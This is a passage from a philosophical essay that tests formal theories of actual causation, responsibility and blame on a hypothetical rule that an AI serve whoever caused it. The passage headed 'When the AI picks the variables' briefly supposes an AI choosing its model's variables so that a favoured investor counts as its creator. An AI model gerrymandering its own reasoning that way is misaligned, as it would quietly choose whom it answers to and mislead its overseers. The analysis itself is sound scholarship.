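More recent work gives little reason to expect a different family of definitions to shorten the list. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) starts from the purpose of claims about actual causes, which he takes to be communicating and learning a causal model, instead of trying to match intuitions about examples. He defines an actual cause as something the effect depends on in some simplified version of the model. A necessary ancestor meets this definition in any simplification that keeps the line of descent.

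Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, examines seven definitions that Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have published since 2020. Andreas and Günther sort these into three competing types. The first type removes the cause and checks whether the effect disappears. The second starts with cause and effect both undecided, adds the cause and checks whether the effect follows. The third checks whether the cause belongs to a minimal set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. Beckers proves that their newest definition can be written in all three ways without changing what it counts as a cause. So someone who tries to exclude ancestors by replacing "what if this had not happened?" with a different question may still get the same people.

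In the same paper, Andreas and Günther do identify one kind of condition that can keep a but-for cause from counting as a cause. They label one value of each variable as the default and the other as deviant, and their definition places a condition on which values are deviant. Halpern added a similar condition in his 2016 book by ranking situations by how normal they are. Unlike anything in AC1 to AC3, such a ranking could in principle exclude a necessary ancestor from the causes.

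## How the choice of model settles the answer

Under all the Halpern–Pearl definitions, an event is a cause only relative to a model, so the same event can be a cause in one model and not in another, even if both describe the facts correctly. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2010) argue that once the modeller has picked the variables, the world determines which equations correctly predict the effects of interventions. But the world doesn't determine which variables to pick, so they conclude that judgements of actual causation are partly subjective. That is tolerable when two experts discuss a traffic accident, but it matters more if an AI has to serve whoever counts as a cause.

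### Who gets a variable

If the modeller treats the ancestor A as background, the context determines L directly, and the other equations in the training-run model stay the same. Any prediction that both models can make is the same in each. But only endogenous variables can be causes, so the ancestor is no longer a cause of the AI, and neither are her own ancestors.

The modeller set this cutoff by hand, though it looks like the one we wanted. The same move would remove the lead researcher, and the predictions would be just as accurate. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) illustrates the problem with an election. A Republican wins a safe seat. Jack, a loyal Republican, and Jill, who normally votes Democrat, both stayed home. A simple model counts both abstentions as causes of the victory. If the modeller takes their preferences for granted and makes them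 exogenous, only Jill's abstention counts. Halpern finds this solution "somewhat draconian" and asks how strong a preference must be before the modeller can take it for granted. He prefers to grade causes by how normal the alternatives are, which doesn't settle where to draw the line.

Halpern and Hitchcock offer one principled reason for leaving something out. On a simple counterfactual theory, Jones's birth is a cause of his death, though a coroner would not list it as one. They point out that the question at an inquest is why Jones died just before his eightieth birthday instead of living on. Both possibilities presuppose his birth. If the model also had a variable for his birth and we set it to 0, meaning he was never born, the variable for his death would have no value to take. So his birth cannot be a cause in a model with this death variable.

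Similar reasoning can exclude the ancestor. In the training-run model, L = 0 covers both L doing something else and L never existing. If we instead give L the values "orders this run" and "works on another project", L exists under both, so A no longer fits in the model. People probably think much like this when they ask who made an AI, assuming that the people involved exist and asking what they did.

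But this also removes some builders. An engineer's choice between two of the lab's projects presupposes that somebody founded the lab, so the founder could not be a cause in a model with that variable, even if they designed the whole system. The modeller also doesn't have to choose these values. A model is just as accurate if L's variable has a third value for L never existing, and the ancestor is then a cause again.

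### How finely to describe the AI

The effect needs a variable too. In the training-run model it has two values, depending on whether a system of this kind exists. A finer variable could have a separate value for every possible set of weights. Suppose somebody postponed a meeting, so the run began a day late and ended with slightly different weights. The postponement is a but-for cause of those weights, so it is an actual cause of them under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions.

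In 1986 Lewis called an event *fragile* if it could not have happened at a different time or in a different way. Treating all events as very fragile would solve the problem of Suzy and Billy, because Billy's rock would have produced a slightly different shattering. Lewis rejected this because it counts too many things as causes. In his example, a man eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The food slows the poison, so he dies a little later than he would have on an empty stomach. If his death is very fragile, the dinner is one of its causes, which Lewis thought was plainly wrong.

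A coarse description has the opposite fault. If a rival lab would have trained a similar system had this lab not done so, then this lab's decision to train is not a but-for cause of there being a system of this kind. The Halpern–Pearl test can still count the decision as a cause by holding fixed that the rival did not train, as with the two chip suppliers, but it then counts the ancestor as a cause in the same way.

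The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer proposed in 2005 that a causal claim has four parts instead of two: one event, rather than some alternative, causes another event, rather than some alternative. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, builds on this idea and adds that the alternatives have to match along a chain of causes. On this view nobody needs to settle how fragile the AI is. We only have to specify what we are comparing it with. For a lab with a rival waiting, three comparisons give these but-for causes:

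| Effect and alternative | The lab's decision to train | The postponed meeting | An ancestor of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system of this kind, rather than none | No | No | No |
| This system, rather than the rival's | Yes | No | Yes |
| These weights, rather than any others | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle row is the most promising, since it includes the lab and leaves out the meeting. It requires judging that a day's delay gives the same system and the rival's work gives a different one. That judgement seems reasonable here, though it would be harder to make if the rival had hired half the team and copied the code. A larger problem is that every row gives the same answer for the ancestor as for the lab. She contributed through the lab, so no description of the effect separates them.

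In the first row, a more remote ancestor can even do better than the lab. Someone who lived before the identical ancestors point is probably an ancestor of the rival's staff too. Without that person, neither team would have existed, and there would have been no system of this kind unless other people had taken the teams' places.

Whether the lab counts also depends on which possibilities the modeller allows. Suppose we model the bottle with a single variable for whose rock hit it, Suzy's or Billy's. The shattering then never depends on Suzy's throw. Halpern and Hitchcock reject this model because the values of one variable should exclude each other, and both rocks might have hit, or neither. In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, the philosopher Jenn McDonald argues that whether values exclude each other is relative to what the modeller takes for granted. In one example,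 a switch connects two lamps but can complete only one circuit at a time. A single variable should represent both lamps if we take the wiring for granted, because they cannot both be on, but they need two variables if we allow for an extra piece of wire.

Suppose a government owns the only data centre large enough for the training run and will certainly lend it to one of the two labs. If we take the loan for granted, the causal model should have a single variable for which lab trains. A system of this kind exists whichever lab that is, so the lab's training run is not a cause of its existence. If we allow that the data centre might have stood empty, each lab needs its own variable. We can then hold fixed that the rival did not train, and since no such system would then exist without the lab's run, the run is a cause. McDonald concludes that causation is relative to the background possibilities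 but still real, because once we settle those possibilities, what causes what is not up to us. An instruction to serve "whoever caused you" would therefore have to specify them too.

### Adding variables in the middle

Under the 2015 definition, the investors V1 and V2 are each only part of a cause, like the lightning and the match in the forest fire. Halpern shows that adding variables can turn the lightning and the match into full causes. For the investors, we can add three variables that record whether the money came from V1 alone, from V2 alone or from both. The run has enough money if any of them is 1. Both investors paid, so the first two are 0, and the test allows us to hold them at 0. If we then remove V1's payment, the third variable also becomes 0, the run has no money, and there is no AI. V1 is now a full cause, and by the same argument so is V2. Adding variables for which engineers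 did the work would make the engineers full causes in the same way.

The modeller could also add just one variable, which records whether V2 alone paid, and have the run get its money if V1 paid or V2 alone did. V1 is again a full cause, because if we hold the new variable at 0 and take V1's payment away, the run has no money. But V2 is no longer even part of a cause.

Halpern considers this a strength of the definition. In his version, somebody who adds only the variable for the match acting alone cares only whether the fire was due to lightning, and the model reflects that. This defence is fair if the modeller already has a question in mind. It does not help an AI trying to work out which investor to count, because V1 and V2 paid the same amounts in all three models.

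### What makes a model appropriate

A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident has to defend a model, and the opposing lawyer has to know what counts as a fair attack on it. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest some standards for both:

- If two events compete to be the cause, the model needs a variable that differs according to which one it was. To show that A's bullet killed the victim and B's did not, a lawyer might point to the side on which the bullet entered.
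- Variables need enough values. If a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, a model in which each can only give that order or stay silent has no way to express that the soldiers would obey the major if the orders conflicted.
- Different variables should not overlap logically. Martha cannot say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", but the one does not cause the other.

These standards would help find the builders. The first would require a record of whether Ann or Bo started the run. But Halpern and Hitchcock accept that such considerations usually leave several acceptable models. The training-run model meets all three standards with or without the ancestor, and so do the different models of the investors.

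They also suggest checking whether the verdict changes as more variables are added to the model. If it stays the same, that is a good reason to accept it. If it keeps changing, a lawyer should be able to object to any model that happens to favour one side.

Halpern later proved that the verdict can keep changing forever as variables are added, even if each addition is a *conservative extension*, which leaves unchanged how the old variables respond to any intervention on them. Take somebody in Lima who ate breakfast at home on the day of the training run. Eating at home is not a cause of the AI. Suppose we add a variable for whether a saboteur was waiting at the local café. There was no saboteur, but if there had been, and the person had gone there and let slip a password, the AI would never have existed. The 2005 definition allows us to imagine the saboteur, so eating at home becomes a cause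 of the AI. Under the 2015 definition, it becomes part of a cause, together with the saboteur's absence. Another variable can cancel this effect, and a third can bring it back.

Halpern does not think this matters much in practice, because the variables that create the problem have to take abnormal values. Suppose that any departure from the new variables' equations makes a situation less normal than the actual one, and that we ignore such situations. Halpern proves that a single event that is not a cause then cannot become one in a conservative extension, though a cause can still become a non-cause. For causes made up of several events, a non-cause can become a cause, but a verdict cannot go from yes to no and back to yes.

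So the breakfast stays off the list, but only under an assumption that Halpern himself calls strong. The assumption is, in effect, that what actually happened with each new variable was normal. The theorem also guarantees only that non-causes stay non-causes, so an AI that learned more detail could still remove builders from its list.

### A theory that ignores unimportant variables

Gallow tries to keep a theory's verdicts from depending on the choice of model. Gallow calls a theory *model-invariant* if its verdicts stay the same when we remove inessential variables from a correct model. For example, a model of a match and its flame needs no variable for oxygen as long as oxygen is present, and a model of a light switch can leave out the filament.

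The older theories, including all the Halpern–Pearl definitions, fail this test. Let F1 stand for whether the first supplier ships its chips, and add a variable D for whether those chips arrive. The run has chips if D or F2 is 1. The first supplier's shipment is a cause, because the run would have had no chips without it if we hold fixed that the second supplier delivered nothing. But F2 is inessential here, so we can replace it with its equation, "not F1". The run now has chips if D is 1 or F1 is 0, so it would have had chips even if the first supplier hadn't shipped. With F2 gone, holding another variable fixed can't change that, and the shipment is no longer a cause.

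Gallow's theory checks the chain one link at a time, keeping the other inputs to that link as they actually were. The chips' arrival depends on F1 shipping them. Given that F1 did ship them, whether the run has chips depends on their arrival. F1's shipment is therefore a cause, whether or not the model includes F2. Andreas and Günther defend a different analysis in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* and call Gallow's 2021 version the strongest competitor to their own.

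Invariance also makes it harder to rule out the ancestor by omitting her from the model. Gallow's principle compares models that contain both the candidate cause and the effect, so a model without the ancestor can't be used to decide whether she is a cause. When a model includes her, the chain from A to L to the AI passes Gallow's test at every link, provided that having a child, ordering the run and the AI's existence all count as departures from a default. Gallow's theory needs this distinction between default and deviant values but provides no way to draw it outside simple examples.

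The engineers E1, E2 and E3 are in the same position as three legislators Gallow discusses, who all vote for a pay rise that needs only two votes. Gallow accepts that no single vote caused the result and that the votes caused it jointly, but admits that most philosophers of causation would disagree. The theory therefore gives a stable answer, but under it the ancestor is a cause by herself and no single engineer is.

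### When the AI picks the variables

An AI that builds its own model of the world has no opponent to challenge its choice of variables. If it would rather serve V1 than V2, it can include the one variable that rules out V2 as its creator, and every equation in its model will still be true.

Even an honest AI would often learn things that Halpern's theorem does not cover. Suppose it first believes that there would have been no chips without F1, and then discovers F2. This discovery is not a conservative extension, because it changes what the AI believes would have happened if F1 had failed. The same goes for discovering Bo or a rival lab. Halpern illustrates growing knowledge with a child who first thinks that throwing a rock breaks a bottle and later learns that the rock has to hit it. He expects few further discoveries to matter, since we would probably have noticed the important variables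 already. That expectation is reasonable for the bottle but less reasonable for an AI that may come to know far more about its origins than its designers did.

The theorem also assumes that the old variables remain, but an AI that changes its basic concepts may replace them. Halpern discusses an example by Ned Hall that shows what can go wrong. Suppose two labs decide independently to train systems, and each system depends only on its own lab's decision. We then replace the variable for the first lab's decision with one for whether the two labs decided alike. This loses no information, because we can still work out the first lab's decision from the second lab's decision and the new variable. But if we hold the new variable fixed and change the second lab's decision, the first lab's system disappears, so the second lab has become a cause of the first lab's AI.

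Hall calls this kind of result "plainly silly". Halpern replies that it is silly only if the original variables describe the situation correctly, and he gives an opinion poll example in which the replacement variables would be right. An experiment could decide between the two descriptions by changing the second lab's decision and checking whether the first lab's system goes away. But an AI cannot rerun its own creation, so it would have to rely on what it knows about other labs and other training runs.

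One way to take the choice of model away from the AI is to consider many models at once. According to McDonald, most theories count an event as a cause if it is a cause in at least one suitable model. McDonald objects with a case in which the Prince of Wales promises to water a plant but eats biscuits instead. He can't do both, because the greenhouse is open only during the twenty minutes when the biscuits are out at the far end of the palace. A model with just those two options is accurate, and in it eating the biscuits causes the plant's death. By the same reasoning, a regulator who went to a conference instead of a hearing that would have blocked the AI would count as having helped create it by going to the conference.

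The opposite rule counts only events that are causes in every correct model that includes them. This prevents people from choosing a model to get the answer they want, but in the training-run example it excludes both investors, all three engineers and the first supplier, because for each of them there is a correct model in which they are not a cause. A and L remain, since both are but-for causes however we divide up the rest.

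If the designer instead fixes the variables in advance, the list will be in the designer's own concepts and can lose its meaning when the AI's concepts change, just as a name or a photograph can. A causal definition was supposed to avoid this problem.

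## Degrees of responsibility and blame

Every test so far gives a yes or a no. Under the older Halpern–Pearl definitions, an engineer who spent two years on the AI and an ancestor who had a child a thousand years ago both count as causes of it. A graded measure might do better, because the builders could have the highest scores.

The best-known measure comes from Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*. Suppose Mr. B beats Mr. G in an election by 11 votes to 0. Each of the 11 voters is a cause of the victory, but each seems less responsible for it than if the vote had been 6–5. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of responsibility* of an event for an effect as

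1/(*N* + 1)

where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the effect depend on the event. An event that is not a cause scores 0. In the 6–5 election, the result already depends on each winning vote, so *N* is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. At 11–0, five other people have to switch sides before any one vote matters, so each voter scores 1/6. At 1001–0, it takes 500 switches and the score is 1/501.

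In the example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 because one change, Billy not throwing, would make the shattering depend on her throw. They give Billy 0 because he is not a cause of the shattering.

Suzy's 1/2 does not quite follow from Chockler and Halpern's formal definition, which counts only the variables whose values change. Holding fixed that Billy's rock did not hit changes no values, so *N* is 0 and Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1. They point this out and restore the 1/2 by ruling out the situation this argument relies on, in which Suzy does not throw and Billy throws and misses despite his perfect aim.

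Halpern later adapted the measure to his modified definition. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) uses a form of this measure that scores a single action as 1 divided by the sum of the number of events in the cause and the number of variables held fixed. If the action is part of more than one cause, it gets the highest of the resulting scores. Suzy's throw is a cause by itself with one variable held fixed, so she scores 1/2. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) restates the 2004 formula to also count every variable held fixed, whether or not its value changes.

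### Scores for the training run

In the training-run model, the AI depends on the ancestor A and the lead researcher L as things stand, so both score 1. It would depend on engineer E1 if one of the other engineers had stayed at home, and on investor V1 if investor V2 had not paid, so each engineer and each investor scores 1/2. The standby supplier F2 is not a cause and scores 0.

The score of F1, which delivered the chips, depends on the version. Under the 2004 definition, we can hold F2's non-delivery at its actual value. This counts as no change, so F1 scores 1. We might object, as with Billy, that a supplier standing ready would have delivered if F1 had not. But if we rule out the situation where F2 is ready and neither supplier delivers, no other change makes the AI depend on F1, and F1's score drops to 0. To get 1/2, we have to add a variable for whether F2 was ready and suppose that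 it wasn't. The later version gives 1/2 directly, because it counts both F1's delivery and the one variable held fixed, F2's non-delivery. It also puts F1 level with E1, which the modified definition by itself did not.

Suppose the lab also hired 1,000 raters to judge the AI's answers during training, and any 900 would have been enough. A hundred others would have to drop out before the AI depended on a particular rater, so each rater's degree of responsibility is 1/101.

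| Contributor | 2004 definition | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| A, the ancestor | 1 | 1 |
| L, the lead researcher | 1 | 1 |
| F1, the supplier | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each engineer | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each investor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each of 1,000 raters | 1/101 | 1/101 |
| F2, the standby supplier | 0 | 0 |

The low score for raters looks right, but for the wrong reason, since it depends on how many raters the lab hired. If the lab had hired exactly 900, each would have done the same afternoons of work but scored 1, like the lead researcher.

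The score also depends on how the modeller groups people. If one rater has their own variable and the other 999 share one, a single change is enough to make the AI depend on that rater, who then scores 1/2 and ties with the engineers. Chockler and Halpern give the same warning about the 11–0 election, where grouping ten of the voters raises the eleventh voter's score from 1/6 to 1/2.

### Why a necessary ancestor comes first

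The table ranks a long-dead ancestor above all three engineers because the measure depends on how easily the others could have made up for someone's absence, not on how far that person was from the effect.

The same thing happens over much shorter distances. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, discuss a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who had aimed a shotgun at the police. The post-mortem found three wounds, each of which could have killed him. By Chockler and Halpern's formula, each marksman scores 1/3 for the death, while the barrister scores 1 for aiming the gun, because no marksman would have fired otherwise. Those scores may be fair in this case, but they illustrate a general pattern in which people who act together lower one another's scores while a single necessary event further back keeps its full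 score.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check computer systems for fault tolerance. If a component has a high degree of responsibility for the system working, the system is vulnerable to losing it. A well-run lab likewise makes sure that no engineer is indispensable. This lowers the builders' scores, but not the score of a great-grandmother, for whom no one can arrange a backup.

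American tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, often does not reduce responsibility in this way. Chockler and Halpern cite the principle that a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the whole $100 from Suzy. By the same reasoning, E1 should not become less of a builder because the lab hired E3.

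A threshold can't repair the ranking. The ancestor already has the highest possible score, so any cutoff that excludes A excludes everyone.

Changing the formula does not help much either. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the definition "admittedly a naive" one and considers several alternatives, such as making the score fall faster, as 1/2^*N*, or giving some variables more weight than others. The argument for weights is that the original measure ignores the size of a contribution. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes and can split them between candidates, a second voter has one vote, and all 1,001 go to the winner. The second voter scores 1/2, because that one vote would have decided the election if the first voter had split 500–500.

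Chockler and Halpern illustrate weights with a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They say that each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and that weights would give more to the first. By their formula, though, both should score 1, because the porch would have held if either person had dumped nothing. Weights don't change this, because they apply to the changes needed before the outcome depends on someone, and here no changes are needed. The ancestor also scores 1, because both 1/2^*N* and the weighted formulas give 1 to every but-for cause, however small or remote.

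### Degree of blame

The ancestor did not know that having a child would lead to an AI. Chockler and Halpern's second measure, the *degree of blame*, accounts for this. It is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what the agent believed before acting. Despite the name, the definition works equally well for outcomes that deserve credit.

Let *K* be the set of situations that the agent considers possible before acting, each consisting of a causal model *M* and a context *u*, and let Pr be the probability the agent gives to each. The degree of blame for setting *X* to *x*, with respect to an effect φ, is

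Σ dr((*M*<sub>*X*←*x*</sub>, *u*), *X* = *x*, φ) · Pr(*M*, *u*)

summed over the situations in *K*. Here dr is the degree of responsibility, and the subscript means that we work it out on the supposition that the agent did act.

In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen in a firing squad shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, the other nine have blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which one is live. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each of them thought they had a one in ten chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

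In the training run, suppose that before starting work E1 thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that both other engineers will take part, a 40 per cent chance that only one will, and a 20 per cent chance that the project will collapse. E1's degree of responsibility would be 1/2, 1 and 0 respectively in these cases, so E1's degree of blame is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6.

For an ancestor who had a child in the year 1000, none of the models in *K* has a variable for the AI, so the natural reading is that the degree of blame is 0. Chockler and Halpern say the same of a doctor who never considers that a drug might kill the patient. They add that a lawyer could reply that the doctor should have known, since the side effects are in the medical literature. That reply doesn't work against the ancestor, because however diligent the ancestor had been, the chance of this child leading to this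 AI would have looked negligible. Unlike every earlier test, degree of blame gives a reason for leaving the ancestor out, not just a date. Courts use a related idea, foreseeability, to limit liability.

Degree of blame can also include contributors whom the modified definition misses. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Only the first company is a cause under the modified definition. But if the second company did not know how much the first would dump, it should have expected some chance of making the difference, so it has some degree of blame. For the same reason, an investor who puts up 60 million dollars for a run that costs 80 million, without knowing that somebody else will put up 100 million, gets some credit.

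These degrees of blame depend on using beliefs from before the action. Chockler and Halpern mention three sets of beliefs that legal theories have considered relevant: what the agent believed beforehand, what the agent should have believed beforehand, and what the agent believed afterwards. Under the third, someone who has learned exactly what happened has a degree of blame equal to their degree of responsibility. If an AI used its own knowledge of history instead of the ancestor's beliefs, A's degree of blame would return to 1.

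### Uninformed engineers and well-informed outsiders

A lab that works in secret might tell an engineer that a piece of software is for forecasting the weather. If the software then becomes part of the AI, the engineer helped build the AI but has a degree of blame of 0. Considering what the engineer should have known can raise the degree of blame only if the engineer had some way to find out, which a good secrecy policy is designed to prevent.

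Engineers who know what they are working on can also get a lower degree of blame if they are pessimistic about it. Many ambitious projects look likely to fail at the start. If one founder thinks the AI has a 1 per cent chance of ever working and another is certain it will, their degrees of blame may differ by a factor of a hundred even though they did the same work.

People outside the lab may know enough to have a high degree of blame. If a regulator could have refused the permit and was sure that the run would go ahead otherwise, the regulator's degrees of responsibility and blame are both 1. The neighbour who thought about burning down the data centre and decided against it may also have a degree of blame close to 1. E1, who knew that E2 and E3 would both turn up and that nothing else would go wrong, has a degree of blame of 1/2.

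A false belief can give a high degree of blame to somebody who had no effect on the outcome. Chockler and Halpern note that a marksman who is wrongly certain of having the live bullets has a degree of blame of 1 and a degree of responsibility of 0. Similarly, a blogger may be convinced that a post will persuade a lab to build an AI, when nobody at the lab ever reads it. We could exclude the blogger by requiring both a high degree of blame and a positive degree of responsibility. The regulator would still pass this test, and the engineer who thought the software was for weather forecasts would still fail it.

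The AI would also have to find out what people believed, perhaps decades earlier, including the probabilities they gave to different causal models. Halpern admits that this may not be easy, since companies and defendants delete emails to hide what they knew and when. If being a builder depends on having expected the AI, people who want to count as its creators would have a reason to do the opposite and leave diaries that confidently predict it. A criterion for builders was supposed to be safe from edited records, but this one depends on records of what people believed, which are the easiest to fake.

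Knowing that something will happen is different from wanting it to happen. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that capturing intention would take a more detailed model of people's motives and preferences. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore model an agent's beliefs together with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome.

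### Sharing out a fixed total

Degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed number. In the later version, the degrees of the eight contributors to the training run other than F2 add up to 5, and the 1,000 raters would add nearly 10 more. This is not necessarily a fault. Lagnado and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's view that several people can each be fully, though not solely, responsible for what a group does.

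But quite different cases can get the same score. Chockler and Halpern point out that a voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both score 1, although the second might fairly say that 99 other people did the same. They mention work by Halpern and Itzhak Gilboa on a definition that would separate these cases using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's gains among its members.

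To calculate it, we imagine the contributors arriving one at a time in random order. The person whose arrival first makes the outcome possible gets all the credit for that order, and each person's share is their average credit over all orders. In the 100–99 election, all hundred winning votes are needed, so the last of those voters to arrive gets the credit and each one's share is 1/100. In the 1–0 election, the single voter's share is 1.

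Now take one necessary ancestor, A, and two investors, either of whom could have paid for the AI. There are six possible orders:

- If A arrives first, the next investor completes the group. This happens in two orders, one for each investor.
- If A arrives second or third, at least one investor is already there, so A completes the group. This happens in the other four orders.

A's share is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, and each investor's is 1/6.

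Adding more necessary ancestors shrinks each investor's share of the credit. With *n* ancestors, an investor gets the credit only by arriving after all of them and before the other investor, which happens with probability 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)). Each investor's share is therefore 1/12 with two ancestors and 1/1,722 with a single line of forty, at which point the ancestors together have more than 99.8 per cent of the credit. Degree of responsibility at least avoids this problem, since adding an ancestor to the model leaves an engineer's score at 1/2.

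The full training run gives similar results. Leaving out the suppliers and raters, A and L each get about 32 per cent, each engineer gets 8.6 per cent and each investor gets 5.2 per cent. The ancestor gets more than the three engineers combined.

Other ways of counting cannot reverse this order. Any group of contributors that would succeed with E1 but fail without E1 must include A, because no group succeeds without A. The group would also fail without A, so A is critical to every group to which E1 is critical. Any rule that gives credit for being critical, and treats everyone alike, must therefore give A at least as much credit as E1. One such rule is the Banzhaf index, another measure from game theory, which counts the groups to which a person is critical and ignores the order of arrival. With one ancestor and two investors, A is critical in three of the four possible combinations of the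 other two people, and each investor in only one.

In 2009, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed a measure of degrees of causation based on the NESS test. Roughly, the more sufficient sets of conditions a person is necessary to, the greater that person's degree of causation. The simplest version counts how many of the six minimal sufficient sets in the training-run model without F2 each person belongs to. A and L belong to all six, each engineer to four and each investor to three. Unlike degree of responsibility, this measure separates engineers from investors, but the ancestor is still tied for the highest count.

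Researchers who study teams of AI agents have found another difficulty when one agent acts several times. Suppose Ann has a backup script that she would run if her first one failed. In the later version of degree of responsibility, running the first script is one event and not running the second is one variable held fixed, so preparing her own backup halves Ann's responsibility from 1 to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose measures that avoid this by not counting an agent's own actions among the variables held fixed, which would restore Ann's score to 1.

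Their measures also depend on how many causes an agent takes part in, which requires deciding what to count. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested several versions of the measures on a card game between two teams of two. In one simple five-round game that ended in a draw, they found 19 combinations of a cause and the conditions under which it made a difference to the result. When they counted only distinct causes, one player had most of the responsibility for the team's failure to win. As they included more detail about the alternatives, most of it shifted to that player's teammate. The game had known rules and a complete record of every move, which an AI investigating its own origins would not have.

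### How people divide responsibility

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgements follow Chockler and Halpern's formula. Lagnado and colleagues asked 40 people to judge contestants in an imaginary game show. Each contestant had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times, and the teams differed in how many members had to succeed for the team to win. Participants saw nine sets of four results and used a slider to rate how responsible player A was for each result.

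The formula predicted people's ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 over the whole experiment. In one set, the rules stayed the same and only the other players' results varied. Player A's average rating was 48 out of 100 when two changes were needed to make A decisive, about 58 when one was needed, and 82 or 90 when A was already decisive.

But participants also cared about how important a player had seemed before the game began, which Lagnado and colleagues call *criticality*. When everyone failed, they held A more responsible if every player had been needed than if a single success would have been enough. The formula predicts the reverse, because A's success alone would have saved the team if one success was enough, but would have changed nothing if every player was needed. Adding criticality to the model raised the correlation to 0.90.

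Criticality would not help exclude the ancestor. In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum define criticality as 1 minus the ratio of the probability of success without a person's contribution to the probability with it. Suppose each engineer and investor had an even chance of contributing. An engineer's criticality is then 2/3 and an investor's is 1/2. The ancestor's is 1, since the probability of success without the ancestor is zero.

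In both experiments, participants judged only members of the same team or committee, so the experimenters had already chosen the candidates. The results may therefore show how people would divide credit among a lab's engineers, but not whether they would include an engineer's great-grandmother among the candidates.

The voting experiment points to something that could separate them. Gerstenberg and colleagues showed 208 people the votes of committees with three or five members, in 170 situations. The situations differed in the members' parties, which party supported the policy, and how many votes it needed to pass. Participants rated how responsible particular members were for the result, which gave 250 average ratings. A model that used only criticality and closeness to being decisive explained 33 per cent of the variation in these averages. Adding whether a vote was normal, and whether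 the policy had passed, raised this to 62 per cent.

A vote counted as abnormal if it went against the member's party or against the rest of the committee. In the full model, a lone vote on a committee of five got about 22 points more responsibility than a unanimous one, other things being equal. Going from the least decisive vote to a fully decisive one added only about 12 points. An ancestor is fully decisive, but having a child is very normal, which would lower the ancestor's share of responsibility.

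## Normality and the causes people single out

If someone drops a lit match in a barn and the barn burns down, people say the match caused the fire. They don't say the oxygen did, although there would have been no fire without it. Philosophers call the oxygen a *background condition*, something the effect needed but that people don't usually call a cause. The obvious explanation is that barns always contain oxygen and rarely contain lit matches. Having children is also normal, so the ancestors of the people who built an AI may be background conditions too.

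### Ranking situations by how normal they are

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) builds this idea into the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition by adding a *normality ordering* on worlds. A *world* is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables, and *s* ⪰ *t* means that world *s* is at least as normal as world *t*. The ordering is transitive, so if *s* ⪰ *t* and *t* ⪰ *u*, then *s* ⪰ *u*. But it need not rank every pair. If one world has a more typical value for some variable and a less typical value for another, the two are usually incomparable, which is different from being tied.

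The revised test changes only the first part of AC2, which requires an altered situation where changing the candidate cause prevents the effect. Such a situation is called a *witness*, and it now counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The ordering also grades causes, because the more normal an event's best witness is, the more willing people should be to call the event a cause.

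For the fire, the witness for the match is a world with oxygen and no lit match. The witness for the oxygen is a world with a lit match and no oxygen. Most people would rank the worlds like this:

(no match, oxygen) ≻ (match, oxygen) ≻ (match, no oxygen)

The actual world ranks in the middle. The match is a cause because its witness is more normal than the actual world, while the oxygen is not a cause because its witness is less normal. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the ranking would be different, and an oxygen leak could count as a cause.

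The normality ordering does not affect what would have happened if things had gone differently, which still depends only on the equations. An ancestor is therefore still a but-for cause of the AI, but no longer automatically counts as an actual cause.

The revised test also excludes some people who merely failed to interfere. The neighbour who could have burned down the data centre is no longer a cause, because arson is less normal than leaving the building alone. A guard who stood outside the data centre when nobody attacked it was a cause under the 2005 definition, which lets us imagine an attacker. The guard is not a cause under the revised test, because a world with an attacker and no guard is less normal than the actual one. The regulator who approved the lab's application is one of the AI's causes if the rules required a refusal, but not if the application was in order, since refusing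 it would then have been abnormal.

### Experiments on causal selection

Psychologists call the habit of picking out one cause among many *causal selection*. The best-known experiment on it uses a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups usually take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

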